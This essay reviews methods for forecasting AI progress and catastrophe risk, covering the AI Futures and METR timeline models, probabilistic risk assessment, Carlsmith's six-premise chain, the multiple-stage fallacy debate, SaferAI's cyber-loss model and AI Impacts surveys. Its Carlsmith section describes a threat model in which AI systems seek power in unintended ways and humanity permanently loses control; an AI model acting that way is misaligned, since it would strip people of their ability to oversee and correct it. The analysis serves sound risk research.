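The August update also contains a model simple enough to work by hand. It has three parameters: the uplift today (u), the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide (U), and the doubling time (d). The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. The time until the Automated Coder is

t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

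Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who had the impression that progress was slower.

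| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by only four months. Today's uplift matters far more. The last two rows, which use the employees' average and the bottom of METR's range, give dates more than two and a half years apart. Measuring today's uplift better would therefore narrow this forecast more than further thought about what an Automated Coder would be like.

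### METR's simpler model

The full AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built one with eight, partly to see whether the extra detail affected the answer. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, S′ is its rate of growth, C is computing power, and L is human labor. The product CS is effective compute. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so at f = 0.9 each remaining task gets ten times as much human labor. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and computing power, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

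The parameter v determines how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 99^(1/v)-fold increase, which is about a millionfold if 1/v is 3. Kwa assumes that in early 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate held, going from 50% to 99% would take 3.6 years if 1/v is 2, 5.4 years if it is 3, and 7.2 years if it is 4. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2.

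The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa made three assumptions that he considers conservative: AI never automates all of the work, time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially, and extra effort on one task can't make up for neglect of another. After trying several variants, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

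This agreement supports the larger model less than it seems to. Kwa took his parameters partly from other timeline models and partly from informally asking people, so both models may be based on the same guesses. He also doubts that anyone can check the model against past data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

The first equation also shows when AI research would accelerate itself. If AI could do all the work, contrary to Kwa's assumption, labor would grow in proportion to S, and with computing power fixed, the growth rate S′/S would be proportional to S^(α − β). Progress would speed up without any new computers if α were greater than β, and slow down if it were smaller. Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and β between 0.3 and 1, so in most cases progress would slow. The AI Futures Model can produce runaway acceleration because it adds research taste, which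 makes each experiment more valuable as AI improves. Whether AI's research taste will improve fast enough for this is one of the least tested assumptions in either model.

### The surprise of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, allowed an early test of the AI Futures Model. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the assessment to calculate that AI is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

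In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. The group has since revised its forecasts, and all its members now expect one in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used several methods to reach these dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
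| Extend the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method uses the model that had just failed. Under Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of runs pass the filter. In those runs, several guesses took unusual values together, and nobody chose the ranges with such combinations in mind. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the dates later, because the runs that met this requirement had slower growth.

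Filtering corrects a model's parameters but keeps its structure, which may be the source of the error. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% confident in the structure. Under the model, the observed speedup had a 4% chance, and she thinks it would have had a 30% chance under some different structure. By Bayes' rule, her odds fall from 9 to 1 to 1.2 to 1, so she should now be about 55% confident in the model's structure and give the other 45% to structures that nobody has modeled yet.

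Lifland and colleagues examined errors in both the parameters and the structure of their model, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about what went wrong. Their main response to doubts about the model is to use simpler methods as well, and they think modeling errors are very unlikely to undermine their broad conclusions. Using simpler methods is a fair defense against a mistake in the model, but a weaker one against a mistake in the evidence, because those methods draw on METR's assessment or on reports from Anthropic and its employees. If those sources exaggerate the speedup, most of the dates in the table are too early.

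The surprise also exposed the authors' assumption that unknown mistakes would make the model's dates too early. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for such mistakes. His adjustment in August was also toward a later date, but smaller. In November the error turned out to be in the other direction.

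### Disputes over the evidence and the structure

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he explains why he became less convinced. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, computing power for experiments at twice its usual trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

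Tadepalli also distrusts what employees say about uplift. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported figure reached 12 in October. He calculates that even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli takes this to imply an uplift of about 1.3, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. However, this comparison leaves out whatever help the older GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

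If he is right, recent progress was closer to the AI Futures Model's forecast than the AI Futures group believes, and the group's August dates need less revision. But some of his argument is compatible with faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if progress has sped up, then either AI adds more research labor than expected, labor achieves more than expected, or some other input grew. Doubts about how much labor AI adds make the second explanation more likely, unless hiring or growth in experiment computing sped up significantly. Davidson thinks the evidence counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which extra labor barely helps without more computing power, but not against a milder view, on which computing power caps the speedup at several times today's pace. Davidson expects shorter timelines than before but is less confident of runaway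 progress than the AI Futures group.

Other critics object to the structure of the models. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* criticized the earlier version in 2025, and noted that a revision that June had met some of the objections but not most. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changes one assumption in a model derived from the latest update. He splits research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which an AI can practice because the answer soon becomes clear. The other is judging whether a good score reflects real value, which is much harder to check. In his model, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures group assumes, but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

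Existing tests can't settle which rate is right. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. ronbodkin's slower rate is also an assumption.

The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), drafted largely by language models, recommends that independent institutions test forecasting models as thoroughly as others test climate models. The AI Futures group has made this easier than most forecasters have. It publishes its revisions, whether they move the forecast earlier or later, and its website lets readers change the model's parameters, though they can't change its structure as easily.

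### A date for a capability is not a date for a catastrophe

None of these models contains a variable for harm. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until an AI has some ability from the times until people can no longer change the outcome, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. The AI Futures Model addresses only the first. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future that year.

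The November update also calls for a pause, on the grounds that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. That claim may be right, but someone could reject it and still accept every date in the update.

The dates are also conditional. Since August, the AI Futures group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. Suppose a reader accepts a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 under that condition. If she also sees a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would cut the figure to 10%, her overall estimate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%.

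The chance of a slowdown depends on governments, companies and public opinion, which these models leave out. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that people who forecast AI's abilities well have been much worse at forecasting politics and culture. She points to Kokotajlo's own 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which the technical predictions held up but most of the political ones did not.

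## Causal models that break the risk into steps

Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, and not only when AI could cause one, requires a model of how the harm would happen. Reactor and spacecraft engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the scores for nuclear near misses. They divide an accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates.

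### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of the method, and it used two kinds of diagram. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes the study as an inspiration for work on AI.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in 10. Multiplying the three gives one release of radiation by this route every million years.

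A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. If the failure needs several causes at once, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough and all are rare, she adds them. Two backup pumps that each fail 1% of the time will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that would disable both pumps, the chance of losing both is about 11 in 10,000, so an analyst who overlooks the flood will underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven.

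Estimates for the Space Shuttle show how misleading such figures can be. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

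The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'. NASA had argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This argument inferred how safe the shuttle was from how safe it needed to be. Estimating the risk component by component does not prevent this mistake, because someone who starts from the required answer can choose component figures that produce it.

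AI poses a further problem because the classical method, as Jackson and colleagues explain, assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail. They can roughly do this for a reactor, but AI systems work in open-ended settings and can make errors that are not visible in their output. Most of the probabilities also have to come from judgment because there are so few records to count from.

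### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at Open Philanthropy. It covers only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways that nobody intended and people lose control of them. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

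Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
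| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only a 40% probability, partly because tests may reveal dangerous tendencies before release, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to release systems they distrust. He is more pessimistic about the fourth. If safe systems are much harder to build, he expects the least careful developers to use unsafe ones and competitors to follow. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the defeat of humanity, and that people might respond effectively to damage on that scale.

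He would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios in which one of the premises is false, and he advises readers not to put much weight on any of the numbers. The product is about 1% with low values for every premise and about 40% with high values. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Someone who now considers the first two premises in the table certain, but keeps Carlsmith's other four figures, gets an estimate of 9.9%. Evidence that powerful AI agents are coming soon can therefore at most double Carlsmith's original estimate. Any further increase has to come from the later premises or from scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

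His reviewers also disagreed most about the later premises. The twelve reviewers' overall probabilities ran from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the AI Futures Model, gave 65%. The two almost agreed about the first premise, at 75% and 77%, so evidence about timelines could not bring their forecasts together. But Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, while Kokotajlo gave them 75% and 95%.

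A group of superforecasters showed a similar pattern in 2023. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had (80%, 90% and 58%) and the last three much lower ones (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%, but multiplying their six figures gives only 0.2%. Part of the gap may arise because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the overall answers. Answering step by step may also lower people's estimates.

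### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer with the highest estimate, objects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people tend to put each step near 50% because they want to look reasonably uncertain. Six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject.

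Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each about a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures still implied a 25% chance of nomination, while betting markets put his chance at 75%.

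*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the main error is failing to use conditional probabilities. Anyone estimating the fifth stage has to imagine that Trump has already passed the first four, and revise their opinion of him accordingly.

Conditioning each step's probability on the earlier steps matters most when the steps share a cause. For example, three steps might all depend on how hard AI is to control. Each has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, and a forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The right answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Multiplication gives the same answer if she uses 50% for the first step, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given the first two.

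Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and included a version with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. If his estimates had drifted toward 50%, halving the number of premises should have raised the result. He concedes that this is a weak check, because he was already used to the original six premises when he made the new estimates.

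Carlsmith also replied that some outcomes do require many things to go wrong, and that a shorter chain can hide those requirements. For example, the difficulty of alignment seemed to him largely unrelated to when powerful AI arrives. But he was sympathetic to one of Soares's points about shared causes, that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to take over completely. He had been thinking of revising his fifth premise for this reason.

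Soares also objects that the result depends on which outcome a forecaster breaks into steps. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares uses these numbers, which are not his own estimates, to show that equally moderate figures can produce the opposite conclusion.

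That is a good reason to build the chain from both ends and look for the source of any mismatch, but it explains little of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares's own figures multiply to 77% with three steps and 69% with six. They differ by 8 percentage points, and both are more than 60 points above Carlsmith's 5%. He thinks the technical problem is harder than Carlsmith does and expects governments and companies to waste any warnings they get.

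### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith's calculation uses a single number for each step, though the right number could be ten times lower. The health economist Bates examined the effect of this uncertainty in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay. Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI would be invented and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately direct AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

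Bates then applied a method from a paper on the search for extraterrestrial life. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the products, calculated from odds, was 1.6%.

The products cluster at the low end because high answers can't make up for low ones. A single step at 1% cuts the product a hundredfold, while a step at 100% merely leaves it unchanged. The effect appears with only two steps. If each is equally likely to have a true probability of 90% or 1%, there are three possible results:

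- **Both are high (25% of cases).** The risk is 81%.
- **One is high and one is low (50%).** The risk is 0.9%.
- **Both are low (25%).** The risk is 0.01%.

The median risk is 0.9%, but the mean is 20.7%.

The mean is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $207 billion, nearly all of it from the one case in four where the risk is 81%. A budget based on the median would assume a loss of only $9 billion, but the median shows only that the risk is more likely than not to be small. The whole spread of results is useful to someone who can find out which case is true before committing the money, and Bates recommends spending much more on that kind of research.

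The mean of Bates's simulated products was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. Uncertainty does not by itself lower the mean, because when the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. The 18.7% figure is higher than 9.6% only because Bates calculated it with a different average of the survey answers, the geometric mean of the odds.

Picking each answer separately also treats the steps as unrelated, although people who are pessimistic about one are often pessimistic about others. In an extreme case, one respondent gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates average 47%, but mixing their answers step by step produces a mean of 2.6%. When Bates kept each respondent's real answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. The survey therefore doesn't show that its respondents had overestimated the risk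 by a factor of ten.

### A model of losses from cyberattacks

Step-by-step models are easier to check when they concern harm that already happens. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at the nonprofit SaferAI and tries it on cybercrime.

1. **Choose scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave up to 560 possibilities, from which the researchers picked a small representative set. One example is organized criminals who demand ransoms from small and medium-sized companies.
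2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from each success. The chance of success is itself a product of several stages.
3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** Historical records and specialists supply the figures.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** These are mostly benchmarks whose tasks resemble the work involved in a given stage.
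5. **Estimate the uplift.** Specialists look at about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each, they estimate what value a quantity would take if attackers had an AI that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. The researchers fill in the values between these points, so that a new model's score translates into an estimate of risk.
6. **Simulate.** A program draws a value for each quantity from the specialists' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to give a spread of yearly losses.

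The following invented figures for the ransom scenario show how the quantities combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 5% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $248 million |

The yearly loss grows about 2.5-fold even though no single quantity rises by more than 50%, because the increases multiply. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the effect.

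The specialists follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi survey. They make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and revise them, and the organizers then combine the revised estimates. To reduce overconfidence, each specialist gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

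To combine these ranges, the simulation assumes that each of the four quantities in the right-hand column has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the figure given, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the yearly loss then runs from $28 million to $2.2 billion, a factor of nine in each direction from the median. The median is still $248 million, but the mean is about $600 million, and there is a 15% chance of a loss above $1 billion.

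Events can contradict a forecast in this form. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, its builders will know something is wrong. A warning that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is much harder to refute.

The weakest part of the method is the link from benchmark scores to uplift. Ideally, researchers would measure uplift in trials that compare attackers with and without AI, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper with the full models, notes that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets. Trials also can't measure AI systems that don't exist yet. Few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity to estimate uplift well without trial data. Human experts estimated it for only one scenario, the ransom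 attacks on smaller companies. For the others, language models simulated the experts. The models' answers varied less than the humans', perhaps because the simulated experts were too alike, so their agreement is not much evidence of accuracy.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. They secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging for the baseline figures, but the test involved only one expert and did not cover the uplift estimates.

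The method is harder to apply to an existential catastrophe because loss of control has no non-AI baseline and no yearly losses to compare a forecast with.

### What the 2026 workshop left open

Regulators have begun to ask for such models, although researchers don't yet agree on how to build them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists, find no consensus on what that would be. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote their paper, so some of the doubt comes from people who build these models.

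It is still unclear how many scenarios a model needs. The total risk is the sum of the risks from every scenario, so any scenario the analysts leave out counts as zero. The field also has no settled way to validate a model, combine test results with expert opinion, or decide who should build the models and who should check them.

Researchers also disagree about how to structure these models. The main alternative to separate scenarios is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network can represent shared causes directly, which would address the main objection to Carlsmith's chain, but it requires many more estimates. If an event has ten possible causes, each present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations of causes, and without simplifying assumptions someone has to estimate the event's probability under each combination.

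### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a carefully built model may rest on a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the arguments that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

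A risk model supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. When that figure is tiny, the second term can dominate. Take someone who was 90% confident in the NASA managers' reasoning and thought that, if it was flawed, the engineers' 1 in 100 was right. For her, the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight was

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001009,

or about 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the managers' figure, and more than 99% of it comes from the chance that they were wrong.

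The same reasoning applies to very low estimates of AI risk. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind Thorstad's 1 in 5 million contains a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall probability is about 1 in 2,000. An estimate as low as Thorstad's requires extreme confidence in every part of the argument, including its unstated assumptions.

Allowing for error in an estimate like Carlsmith's 5% can raise or lower it. With a 30% chance that his argument is unsound, the overall probability is 3.9% if the risk in that case is 1%, and 9.6% if it is 20%. His model can't be used to choose between 1% and 20%, so the risk if his argument is unsound has to be estimated from other evidence, such as historical base rates or the judgment of people who reason about the problem differently.

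## Surveys of AI researchers and other specialists

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round and sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered before any of the systems that now hold METR's records existed. The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts has published enough detail about it to show how far such answers can be relied on.

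### The probability of extinction

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked nearly every respondent to the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, two questions that mentioned extinction. In one, respondents supposed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they gave the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of this second question. The first covered future AI advances in general, the second added a deadline of 100 years, and the third covered only cases where people cannot control advanced AI.

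The median was 5% for the five-way question and for the first two direct versions, but 10% for the third. A consistent forecaster could not give the third version a higher probability, since failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The versions were assigned at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

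The means differ more. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 9% in the five-way question, but gave extinction or disempowerment from AI advances an average of 16.2%. The five-way question assumed that the powerful machines exist, which should have raised its figure. But respondents had to split their probability among five outcomes, which may have lowered it, and some may not regard every kind of disempowerment as extremely bad.

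The mean of 16.2% is well above the median of 5% because the answers were unevenly spread. The lower half of respondents averaged at most 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents therefore did not share the belief reported in the headlines of January 2024, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

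About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of the whole sample therefore expected things to go well but also saw a substantial chance of disaster.

### Dates that move with the question

For timing, each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Half of them received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for an event to become that likely. The other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of the event within each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve passes 50%, which need not be a date that anyone expects. If one person is certain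 of 2030 and another of 2090, the average stays at 50% between those dates, although neither person expects the event then.

The survey asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they could do so for every *occupation*. For both questions, it told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

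| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the years | 17 |
| Every task, respondents name the probabilities | 34 |
| Every task, both versions combined | 24 (2047) |
| Every occupation, both versions combined | 93 (2116) |

The forecast wait doubled when respondents were asked for a probability instead of a year, or the reverse. It nearly quadrupled when they were asked when machines could do every occupation instead of every task, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

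Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents expected the automation of all occupations to come later than the automation of all tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would replace their staff, although they were told to consider only when automation would be feasible.

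The choice of question greatly affects a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster believes that machines able to do all human work would bring a 10% chance of immediate catastrophe. Her cumulative risk reaches 5% in 2047 if she takes her dates from the question about tasks, but not until 2116 if she takes them from the question about occupations.

Agreement between surveys made the dates look more stable than they were. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of machines surpassing people at every task by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which 296 researchers gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts also got 2060 in 2022. Over the next year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

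Respondents' expectations about particular abilities changed much less. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so a one-year shift is larger than it sounds, but it is still proportionally smaller than the shift from 37 years to 24 for machines that surpass people at everything. Respondents seem to have revised their general impression of AI progress more than their forecasts of what AI would do next. At least one of those specific forecasts was too slow, since respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics and it took three.

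This suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed an answer when they read the question. They also underestimated how much they disagreed with one another. Individual forecasts varied very widely, but only 10% of the 671 respondents AI Impacts asked said their views on when machines would surpass people differed "a lot" from those of the typical AI researcher.

### Who answered

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), lilly suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised the same question in Scientific American. The low response rate could, in principle, produce a very large error. If all nonrespondents would have answered zero, the true mean would be 2.4% (0.15 × the reported 16.2%), and the true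 median would be zero.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that anything like this happened. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people, which limits how many could have been AI safety specialists.

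Respondents who said they had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote concern about AI, so their answers are the best evidence that campaigners did not produce the headline figure.

Some bias remains. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but they expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so the results would have been more alarming if more of them had taken part. Grace has also heard of researchers who refuse on principle to take part, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be a tenth of nonrespondents.

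### What the respondents know

If people who had barely thought about the subject give the same median as the full sample, the 5% figure may reflect little expertise. Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, objected that the answers did not come from careful analysis of the risk. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, describing their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the relevant non-technical factors.

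AI Impacts defends the survey on two grounds. First, policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Second, the answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The second argument is more secure because it depends only on respondents having answered sincerely. The first also depends on their guesses being more accurate than the alternatives, which the survey cannot test.

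Some respondents unused to probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean something much smaller, such as 0.01%. This would make the median far too high but have little effect on the mean. At least 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, so at most 62% gave 5% or less, and these low answers contribute about 3 points to the mean of 16.2%. Replacing them all with zero would still leave a mean of about 13%. To bring the mean below 1%, a critic would also have to discount the high answers.

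### Worries and policy preferences

Critics also called the questions leading. AI Impacts answers that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. But anyone asked for the probability of extinction has to think about it, regardless of the earlier questions.

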